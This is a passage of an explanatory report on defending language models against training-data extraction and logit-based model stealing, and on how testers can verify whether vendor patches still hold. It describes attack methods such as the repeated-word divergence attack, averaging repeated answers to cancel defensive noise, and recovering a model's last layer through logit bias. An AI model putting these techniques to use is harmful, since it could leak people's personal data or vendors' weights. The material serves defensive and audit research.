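Among the defences against training-data extraction, only differentially private training has a proven limit on how much a model learns from any one passage. In 2025, models trained this way were still about five years behind ordinary models in quality, and the guarantee weakens for text that occurs many times. A different design for the last layer would remove the pattern that logit-based stealing relies on, but in some models that layer would then hold more weights than all the earlier layers combined. Defences with smaller drawbacks mostly reduce or disguise these weaknesses.

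### Removing duplicates before training

Models are most likely to memorise text they see repeatedly, so a developer can deduplicate the training set, keeping only one copy of each text. This happens once, before training, and takes no features away from customers.

Deduplicating the training data doesn't always reduce extraction. The Pythia models come in pairs, one trained on the Pile and one on a deduplicated version of it. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues generated a billion tokens from each model and counted the 50-token sequences that matched known training text.

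| Model | Memorised share of output | Different memorised sequences | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.453% | 811,384 | 4.37 million |
| Pythia 1.4B, deduplicated | 0.578% | 837,582 | 4.15 million |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.548% | 1,281,172 | 6.76 million |
| Pythia 6.9B, deduplicated | 0.596% | 1,313,758 | 6.76 million |

Both models trained on deduplicated data emitted slightly more memorised text than their counterparts trained without deduplication. The memorised share of the smaller model's output rose by more than a quarter, but the number of different memorised sequences rose by only 3%, so the model was mostly repeating the same sequences more often. The estimated totals of memorised sequences, which are often very loose lower bounds, fell by 5% for the smaller model and hardly changed for the larger.

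The benefit could have disappeared in at least two ways. Removing duplicate documents leaves passages that recur inside otherwise different documents, such as a licence notice at the foot of thousands of web pages. Also, if a developer removes a third of the text but trains for the same number of tokens, each remaining document appears in training one and a half times as often. Two pairs of models are too few to show which explanation is right, or whether deduplication works better elsewhere.

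Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026) warn in *Beyond Indistinguishability* that aggressive deduplication could backfire. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on Enron's emails and estimated how easily an attacker could extract each passage. Repetitive form emails were easy to extract, but so were some very unusual passages, which have few plausible continuations once the attacker knows how they begin. Removing near-copies makes the remaining text more distinctive, so it might become easier to extract. They inferred this from one model's results and did not compare models trained with and without deduplication.

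### How differentially private training works

Differential privacy limits how much any one piece of training data can affect the finished model. Suppose a developer could train a model twice, once with a particular passage and once without it. The guarantee is that every possible outcome is nearly as likely in one case as in the other:

Pr[*T*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ exp(*ε*) · Pr[*T*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + *δ*

Here *T* is the training procedure, including its random choices, *D* and *D*′ are training sets that differ by one passage, and *S* is any set of possible models. A smaller *ε* gives a stronger guarantee, and *δ* is a tiny allowance for cases where the main limit fails.

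The usual method changes each training step:

1. The software works out separately how each passage in a batch would change the weights.
2. It scales down any change that exceeds a fixed limit.
3. It adds the changes together, adds random noise in proportion to the limit, and updates the weights.

The limit keeps one unusual passage from having a large effect, and the noise hides the effect that remains. The noise only has to hide one passage's effect, so it does less damage when the batch is large.

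Google used this method to train VaultGemma, an open model with a billion weights. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues report in *VaultGemma* (2025) an *ε* of at most 2 and a *δ* of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Since exp(2) is about 7.4, if an outcome has a probability of one in a million when a given passage is left out of the training data, its probability is at most about 7.4 in a million when the passage is included.

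#### What the guarantee protects

VaultGemma's guarantee covers individual passages of 1,024 tokens, not a whole book or everything the training set contains about one person. Each copy of a repeated sequence counts as a separate passage, and Google sampled some documents up to seven times.

A bound that Liu, Evans and Xiong take from earlier research shows why repetition matters. If *p* is the probability of guessing a text without the model's help, the probability of reconstructing it from the model is at most

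exp(*ε*) / (exp(*ε*) − 1 + 1/*p*) + *δ*

For a random eight-digit number, *p* is one in 100 million. With an *ε* of 2, the bound is about one in 14 million, so the model hardly helps. If the number appears in seven sequences, the guarantee for all seven together has an *ε* of 14, and the bound rises to about 1.2%. The actual probability may be lower, but the increase in the bound means that private training and deduplication work best together.

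The bound is also weak for text that is easy to guess. If an attacker already has an even chance of guessing a sentence, an *ε* of 2 only limits that chance to 88%. Differential privacy limits how much the model adds to what an attacker knows, but a publisher cares whether the model recites the text at all. Liu, Evans and Xiong prove that a low *ε* neither guarantees resistance to extraction nor is necessary for it. When they fine-tuned GPT-2 on the Enron emails with differential privacy, extraction fell, but lowering *ε* further brought limited gains, especially for sequences of only ten tokens.

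Sinha and colleagues tested VaultGemma on about a million samples of its training text. They gave it 50 tokens from each sample and compared the next 50 it produced with the original. They found no exact copies and none within a 10% edit distance, while every other Gemma model they tested had memorised some text. VaultGemma had not gone through alignment training, so learned refusals can't explain the result. However, it is a small model, and larger ones generally memorise more.

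### What does private training cost?

Private training lowers model quality considerably. Sinha and colleagues compared VaultGemma with GPT-2 and with Gemma 3 1B, a model of the same size as VaultGemma but trained without privacy.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
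| SIQA (social situations) | 46.16 | 49.28 | – |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

VaultGemma's developers conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. Private training may not account for the whole gap, because VaultGemma used the older Gemma 2 architecture and training method. VaultGemma lost the most on TriviaQA, which is consistent with an effect of private training, because many of the test's answers depend on facts that appear in few documents.

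Training also took a lot of computing. It ran for 100,000 steps of about 518,000 sequences each, for a total of roughly 53 trillion tokens, or four passes through a dataset of 13 trillion. Google shortened the sequences to 1,024 tokens to make such large batches practical. A frontier vendor would have to do something similar with a far larger model.

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that a privately trained model also makes more false statements, rather than just saying less about rare facts. The team fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, on new Wikipedia articles and had it write each article from its title. Another model then split the generated articles into individual claims and checked them against the originals.

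In articles about AI, 37.7% of the claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 33.8% after private fine-tuning with an *ε* of 16 and 31.6% with an *ε* of 8. The model scored 32.9% before fine-tuning, so at an *ε* of 8 it may have learned nothing useful about these topics. The differences are small, and the one between ordinary fine-tuning and an *ε* of 16 wasn't statistically significant when the team averaged by topic. But human reviewers found more unsupported claims in the privately trained model's articles, and VaultGemma made more factual errors than ordinary Gemma models.

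Noise added during training makes the model less sure of the next token, which leaves more probability for wrong ones. Ramesh and colleagues also found that a fact has to occur several times before a privately trained model learns it. This is hard to avoid, because a method that keeps a model from learning one person's phone number also makes it harder for the model to learn a chemical property that appears on only one web page.

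A vendor could limit the damage by pretraining normally and using differential privacy only for sensitive fine-tuning data, such as medical notes. In the GPT-J tests, this did not noticeably harm what the model already knew. But it protects only the fine-tuning data, so anything the model memorised in pretraining stays in the weights.

### Can a developer remove text afterwards?

Unlearning means changing a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never seen particular training text. The only certain way is to retrain the model without that text, which is expensive to repeat for every deletion request. Developers therefore look for a shorter round of training that makes the model worse at reproducing the chosen passages while keeping its other abilities.

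It is hard to tell whether the text has gone or the model has only stopped emitting it. In Chen and colleagues' tests, GPT-2 stopped giving the right email addresses even though most of the information was still in its weights. That was ordinary forgetting, so it doesn't show how often a method designed for unlearning would fail the same way.

Compression could also reverse unlearning. Many vendors round a model's weights to save memory. Suppose unlearning lowers a weight from 0.52 to 0.48 and the vendor then rounds to the nearest 0.25. Both values round to 0.5, so the weight ends up the same as if the unlearning had never happened. Developers who want to preserve the model's other abilities have a reason to keep the changes small, but small changes are the most likely to be lost in rounding. Larger changes would survive but could do more harm to those abilities.

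A more modest approach is to train a model not to recite memorised text, without claiming that the model has forgotten it. ParaPO rewards the model for preferring other wording to a memorised passage. Liu, Evans and Xiong tested it on Llama 3.1 8B with passages from books, using an estimate of the best possible attack. They assumed an attacker who knows all the text before a passage and can choose the ideal sampling settings for each token. If the correct token ranks *r* in the model's list of likely next tokens, the attacker's chance of getting it is at most 1/*r*. If 48 tokens of a 50-token passage rank first and two rank second, the limit for the whole passage is 1/4, or about one success in four attempts.

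By this measure, an attacker could expect to extract 20% of the passages from the original model within about 4.3 billion queries each, compared with 0.4% from a version with both instruction training and ParaPO. Limiting how many top tokens the API exposed reduced it to 0.03%. All three figures probably overstate the risk from queries, since no real attacker knows the correct token's rank in advance. But the calculation covers only querying, and someone who can fine-tune the model has another way to bring memorised text back.

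### Changing the last layer

The cause of logit-based stealing is easier to locate, since it is the pattern that a short internal vector imposes on the logits. Restricting the API leaves that pattern in place. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, recovered a small open model's entire last layer, up to the usual unknown transformation, using only output tokens and logit bias. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* suggests several changes to the model or its logits instead.

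#### A non-linear step and a wider layer

The most thorough change is to split the last layer in two, with a non-linear step between the parts. The first part turns the internal vector into a longer one, and the second computes the logits.

In the invented four-token model, the internal vectors (1, 2), (3, 1) and (2, −1) produced logits with only two independent directions. Suppose the model now calculates three numbers from each vector: the first number, the second number, and the first minus the second. It then replaces any negative result with zero. The vectors become (1, 2, 0), (3, 1, 2) and (2, 0, 3). None of these is a combination of the other two, so the logits can vary in three independent directions, and an attacker would measure a width of three.

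The longer vector hides the pattern completely only if it has at least as many numbers as the vocabulary has tokens. For a vocabulary of 100,000, the second part then needs at least 10 billion weights, compared with about 410 million in an ordinary last layer for a model of width 4,096. If gpt-3.5-turbo used about 7 billion weights per token, as Finlayson and colleagues guessed, this layer alone would have more than doubled the model's size. Customers would keep every API feature but would presumably pay more and wait longer.

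A smaller increase, say from 4,096 to 8,192, would hide the true width, but the attacker could still measure 8,192 and steal the table of weights after the non-linear step. A new last layer also might not remove the broader patterns that Golowich and colleagues found across sequences of text, since those patterns seem to come from training.

#### False dimensions

A vendor that only wants to hide the width can do so much more cheaply, without retraining, by adding columns to the last layer and random numbers to the end of each internal vector. The added weights are small enough to have little effect on the output but large enough to look like real directions. Carlini and colleagues used this method to make GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, look 1,024 wide.

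The added noise hides the real directions but doesn't remove them. If the model draws new random numbers for every request, an attacker can send the same prompt repeatedly and average the logits. The average of 100 answers contains a tenth as much noise, so the false directions shrink while the real ones stay the same size. Using the same random numbers whenever a prompt recurs would prevent attackers from averaging out the noise this way.

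#### Noise on the logits

A vendor can also add noise to the logits. The noise has to be large, because the attacker only needs to find where the singular values drop. In *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?*, Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026) measured how much noise is needed for Mistral-7B, an open model of width 4,096. They added a fixed amount to the logits of half the tokens, choosing a different half for each prompt. The drop was still obvious when they added 0.1, was only a bend in the curve of singular values at 0.5, and had disappeared at 1.0.

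An attacker can weaken noise that changes with each request by repeating a prompt and averaging the answers. In tests, about 40 answers per prompt were enough for the attack to work again. Deriving the noise from the model's internal vector and a secret key gives the same prompt the same noise every time, so averaging didn't help the attacker, even with more than 50 answers.

They rejected several simpler schemes, and their reasons are instructive:

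- **The same noise for every prompt:** This leaves the pattern essentially unchanged, because every set of logits shifts in the same way.
- **Noise chosen from the last few tokens:** An attacker can end every prompt with the same tokens and get the same noise each time.
- **Noise sorted to match the order of the logits:** This would have protected the model's choice of words, but the sorted noise itself revealed the width. Finlayson and colleagues' later work on rankings points to the same problem.

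Noise can still change which token ranks first. The team's preferred method first applies the softplus function, log(1 + exp(*αz*)), to each logit *z*, with a scale *α* that changes from prompt to prompt. This changes the scores nonlinearly but keeps their order. An attacker could undo this step if it were the only defence, so the team then adds keyed noise to a quarter of the tokens.

| Change to the logits | MMLU score | Stopped the team's attacks? |
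|---|---|---|
| None | 57.78% | No |
| Random noise on a quarter of tokens | 55.28% | Yes |
| Adding 2 to half of the tokens | 49.28% | Yes |
| Adding 3 to a tenth of the tokens | 44.75% | Yes |
| Softplus, then adding 1 to a quarter of tokens | 56.67% | No |
| Softplus, then random noise on a quarter of tokens | 56.55% | Yes |

*Results for Mistral-7B from Boyle and colleagues. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.*

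The preferred method lowers the exam score by 1.2 points, a small loss for customers who only read the text. It is much worse for customers who use log-probabilities to judge how sure the model is, because it shifts about half of the total probability to different tokens, compared with 14% for plain random noise on the same share of tokens. Vendors offer log-probabilities for these customers, so removing the feature openly might serve them better than returning distorted numbers.

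A "yes" in the last column means that the defence withstood attacks devised by the people who designed it, which doesn't prove that it is secure. Boyle and colleagues found a way around the version with a fixed addition and left further attacks on the others to future work. The secret key could also fail if the internal vector varies slightly between identical requests, because even a tiny change would produce completely different noise, which an attacker could again average away. OpenAI's API has returned slightly different numbers for identical requests. Boyle and colleagues mention deriving the noise from the prompt's text instead, which should avoid this problem.

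If vendors add noise only to the probabilities they return, the text still follows the true probabilities, and customers can estimate those by counting how often each token appears across repeated answers. *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025) acknowledges this weakness in its own defence, which inflates the top token's score to hide where the model was unsure. If vendors add the noise before the model chooses a token, counting reveals only the altered probabilities, but the noise also changes the text.

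### Is it better to fix the cause or add cheap patches?

To protect the last layer, restricting log-probabilities and logit bias makes more sense than changing the model's design. Most customers lose little from these restrictions, and nobody has shown a practical use for the stolen weights. A vendor that wants to hide only the model's width doesn't need a layer of 10 billion weights to do it. If someone later extends the attack to deeper layers, the vendor can restrict the API further, and it could still change the design of its next generation of models.

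Memorised text is a harder case. The Llama results support layering defences, since combining instruction training, ParaPO and a limit on the top tokens the API exposed reduced the extractable share from 20% to 0.03%. That may be enough for novels and news articles, because the harm depends on how much text comes out and how easily. The case for layering is weaker for personal data, where a single leak can do the harm. API patches also don't protect open models.

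Leaving personal data out of the training set may be the best way to protect it. Google filtered certain personal information from the data for Gemma 2 and VaultGemma before training. Such filters miss some of it, but whatever they remove can't leak from the weights by any route. Private training then limits the damage from what they miss, but it lowers the model's quality. Few vendors of general-purpose assistants could accept that loss when rivals offer models five years ahead of privately trained ones.

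#### Do vendors use these defences in frontier models?

Google is the clearest example of a vendor that has published a defence against memorisation itself, but it did so for VaultGemma, a research model with a billion weights. Sinha and colleagues described VaultGemma in 2025 as the largest open model trained with differential privacy from the start, and they don't mention using the method for Gemini. They also report that memorisation fell with each generation of ordinary Gemma models, which they credit to changes in architecture and training. Vendors can therefore reduce memorisation without a formal privacy guarantee, though these Gemma models are also open and much smaller than Google's flagship.

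OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response to the model-stealing research, and neither has announced a new kind of last layer. This is weak evidence that they haven't adopted one, because vendors rarely describe the design of their frontier models. A vendor that had added false dimensions would have a particular reason to keep them secret, since the defence works best when attackers believe the width they measure.

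## How can a tester tell whether a patch still holds?

A single leak shows that a patch has failed, but a failed attack doesn't show that the patch works. The vendor may be filtering the prompt, serving a different model, or protecting only one of several endpoints (the addresses where customers' software sends requests). To tell these apart, a tester has to vary the attack, check whether the model has changed, and collect far more answers than a quick replay of the attack provides.

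### Why does a failed replay prove so little?

If a filter blocks the prompt, the model never processes it, so the tester learns nothing about the model. If the vendor has replaced the model, the old attack may fail because it relied on a quirk of the old one. Nasr and colleagues wrote in 2023 that their repeated-word attack was, as far as they knew, specific to gpt-3.5-turbo.

In The Decoder's test after OpenAI's 2023 patch, GPT-3.5 still diverged on Microsoft's Azure cloud but not on OpenAI's own API. Someone who tested only one service would have thought either that the attack no longer worked or that there was no patch. The article doesn't give the dated model version, the settings or the number of attempts, so the two services may also have differed in ways unrelated to the patch.

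Endpoints can also differ in smaller ways. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) queried OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter, a gateway to many vendors. On 24 September 2025, their single-token requests began to fail there because OpenAI now required the maximum answer length to be set to at least 16 tokens. The same requests still worked on OpenAI's own API.

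Ahmed and colleagues ran the experiments for their 2025 book study within about a month because commercial systems change. They notified the vendors on 9 September and checked again when the 90-day disclosure period ended on 9 December. Their procedure still worked on some of the systems, but they don't say which, so readers can't tell which vendors had fixed anything.

By 29 November, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Claude's chat interface, so nobody could repeat the attack there. Withdrawing a model isn't evidence of a patch. The experiments had also used Anthropic's API, where a model can remain available after it leaves the chat interface.

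### A retest in five steps

The three durability tests cover the attack itself. A careful tester also records what they attacked and, where possible, compares the model with a less protected version.

1. Record the exact model version, endpoint, date and settings. Ahmed and colleagues listed gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, whose name includes a date, but also gemini-2.5-pro and grok-3, whose names don't. A later tester can't tell from an undated name whether the vendor has updated the model.
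2. Replay the original attack without changes, on several days. GPT-4.1 sometimes refused a request and later answered the identical one. Running the same software on an open model that is known to leak would show whether a failure is the software's fault.
3. Try a close variant that changes whatever the patch seems to detect, as Dropbox did with pairs of tokens.
4. Try a different route to the same text, such as the fine-tuning interface or another company's cloud.
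5. Compare the results with those from the base model, the version that exists before alignment training, if the vendor allows access to it.

If the original attack works at step 2, the patch has already failed on that endpoint. If only the variant works, the change was an exploit patch.

The base model matters because tests of a chat model can miss what it has memorised, as they did with GPT-3.5. OpenAI had not released GPT-3.5's base model, so Nasr and colleagues used the less conversational instruct version instead. They concluded that outsiders would struggle to test a chat model's privacy without also having access to its base model.

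Even with access to the base model, a tester can miss memorized passages, because different prompts bring out different ones. When the researchers prompted the open model GPT-Neo 6B with random snippets, it reproduced 2,417 passages from a sample of its training data. The model had not reproduced about a quarter of those (618) in an earlier test, which prompted it with the text that preceded each passage. The researchers suspect the earlier test missed them because it looked only at the model's single most likely continuation.

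### How much do 3,000 clean answers show?

Suppose a tester collects *n* independent answers and none contains training text. If the true leak rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

For 3,000 answers, this 95% upper bound is about one leak in 1,000. If the prompts were typical of what customers send, a service that answers 10 million requests a day could still leak 10,000 times a day. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million answers without a leak.

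Small tests can easily miss real leaks. Before fine-tuning, about 0.29% of GPT-3.5's answers to random snippets contained memorised text, so a tester who sent 300 such prompts would have had a 42% chance of not seeing any.

The calculation also assumes that the answers are independent, which they often aren't. A tester might collect 3,000 answers by sending each of 30 prompts 100 times. If each prompt either always leaks or never does, the effective sample size is only 30, and the upper bound on the share of prompts that leak rises to 9.5%.

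The bound applies only to the kind of prompt tested. Some words worked far better than others in the repeated-word attack, so a tester who happened to retest with weak ones could wrongly conclude that a patch worked. An attacker can also keep looking for better prompts after the tester has stopped.

### How does a tester recognise training text?

Vendors keep their training sets secret, so a tester usually has to compare the model's output with a substitute for the training set. Nasr and colleagues combined four public collections into nine terabytes of text and built a suffix array, a sorted index that let them find any sequence quickly. The index took up 45 terabytes. Building it and running all the searches took three weeks on a 176-core machine.

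The researchers estimated that a proxy with only 200 gigabytes of the same text would have revealed slightly under 20% of the memorised text they found. Doubling the full proxy might have revealed another 20%, if the new text resembled the old. Size alone isn't a reliable guide, because one of the four collections in the proxy held about a terabyte and contributed very little.

The team's manual web search found 150 matches and the proxy found 70, probably in part because the two checks used different standards. The manual search accepted text nearly identical to a web page, whereas the proxy counted an output only if at least 80% of its tokens belonged to exact 50-token matches.

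These misses weaken a negative result further. If the proxy detects only 70 of every 150 leaks, finding none in 3,000 answers is compatible with a true rate as high as about 0.21%, roughly twice the earlier bound.

Manual searches also become less reliable with time. Nasr and colleagues published the 100 longest passages they extracted, so a search for them today may turn up the paper instead of the original source. A newer model could also have learned the passages from the paper. Neither method can confirm a match with text that was never public, such as a private document in the training set, which only the vendor can check.

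### Has the model changed since the last test?

Vendors can change a model without changing its name, so a tester also needs a way to notice. The cheapest method uses log-probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the letter "x" to an API repeatedly, asked for one token, and averaged the log-probability of each token the API listed. They compared these averages over time:

*S* = average over tokens of |old average − new average|

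Averaging is necessary because the numbers vary slightly even when the model stays the same. In tests on open models, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

The team tracked 189 endpoints for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, including two on four Azure endpoints and none on 19 OpenAI endpoints. They reported a change only when *S* was above 1.0 and far outside its normal range, so smaller changes at OpenAI could have gone unreported. No vendor confirmed any of the suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply to the team's questions, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details.

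Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found that only 23% of the OpenRouter endpoints they could reach returned log-probabilities. For the rest, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* presents a method for detecting model changes from text alone. A tester looks for prompts where two tokens are almost tied for first place, then sets the temperature as low as possible. Suppose two logits are equal and an update raises one by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's share rises from 50% to 50.25%, which is very hard to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, the token becomes about 22,000 times as likely as the other. On most of the commercial APIs the researchers tested, finding suitable prompts took fewer than 1,500 requests.

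Neither method would work as designed on GPT-6 Astra, which doesn't offer log-probabilities or custom temperatures. A tester could instead compare large samples of ordinary text from different dates, as *You've Changed* (2025) proposes. It also suggests that developers share the cost by running public observatories.

A tester learns more from replaying an old attack if they also test for other changes. A filter on repeated words shouldn't affect the model's answer to the letter "x", so if that answer stays the same while the old attack starts to fail, the vendor has probably added a filter.

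| Result of the old attack | Has the model changed? | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The API returns an error instead of an answer | No sign of it | The vendor filters the prompt |
| The model refuses in its own words | Yes | The vendor retrained the model or changed its hidden instructions |
| The model answers without leaking | Yes | The vendor may have replaced the model, so the result says little about the patch |
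| The model answers without leaking | No sign of it | The test was too small, or the vendor changed a setting |
| The attack works on only one endpoint | Either | The patch doesn't cover every endpoint |

These explanations are only probable, because a vendor can add a filter and update a model in the same week. Change tests can't identify the cause either, since new hardware can alter their results. Faults can also affect only some customers. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues cite infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that went undetected for weeks, although they affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at their peak.

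A tester who buys access from a reseller may not be testing the right model. *KBF* (2026) describes a check based on numerical questions at the edge of what a model knows. Of 28 reseller endpoints, seven gave answers that didn't fit the advertised model, and most of the mismatches involved expensive Claude models. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could recognise test questions and send only those to the advertised model. Buying access directly from the vendor or an authorised cloud service is therefore safer when retesting a patch.

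### Who can give permission to test?

A retest can break a vendor's rules even if the tester means well. After the 2023 paper, ChatGPT flagged requests to repeat a word forever as a possible breach of its terms, so replaying the published attack could put an account at risk. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre wrote in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024) that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who expose flaws.

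Legal protection for security researchers covers only part of this risk. In 2022, the US Justice Department said it would no longer seek criminal charges under the main federal hacking law over good-faith security research, CyberScoop reports. A company can still close a researcher's account or sue. OpenAI invites good-faith researchers to report vulnerabilities and pays rewards through a bug bounty programme, but that doesn't make every test acceptable.

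*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes safe harbours that would protect researchers from legal claims and account suspensions, as long as they disclose their findings responsibly and do not extract or misuse sensitive information. Companies could make much of this commitment by contract, without waiting for legislation. The condition on extraction needs careful wording for memorisation tests, because a successful test may produce somebody's phone number. A vendor could agree beforehand on how much output the tester may collect and when to delete it.

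HackerOne (2026), a company that runs bug bounty programmes, offers a standard agreement for AI research. Organisations that adopt it promise to take no legal action over good-faith tests, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and support researchers if a third party brings a claim. HackerOne's announcement lists Anthropic as a customer but doesn't identify which AI developers have adopted the agreement. HackerOne advises researchers to ask about borderline tests before running them.

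The agreement covers only AI systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls. If OpenAI adopted it, a researcher who wanted to repeat the 2023 comparison might still need Microsoft's permission to test the same model on Azure.
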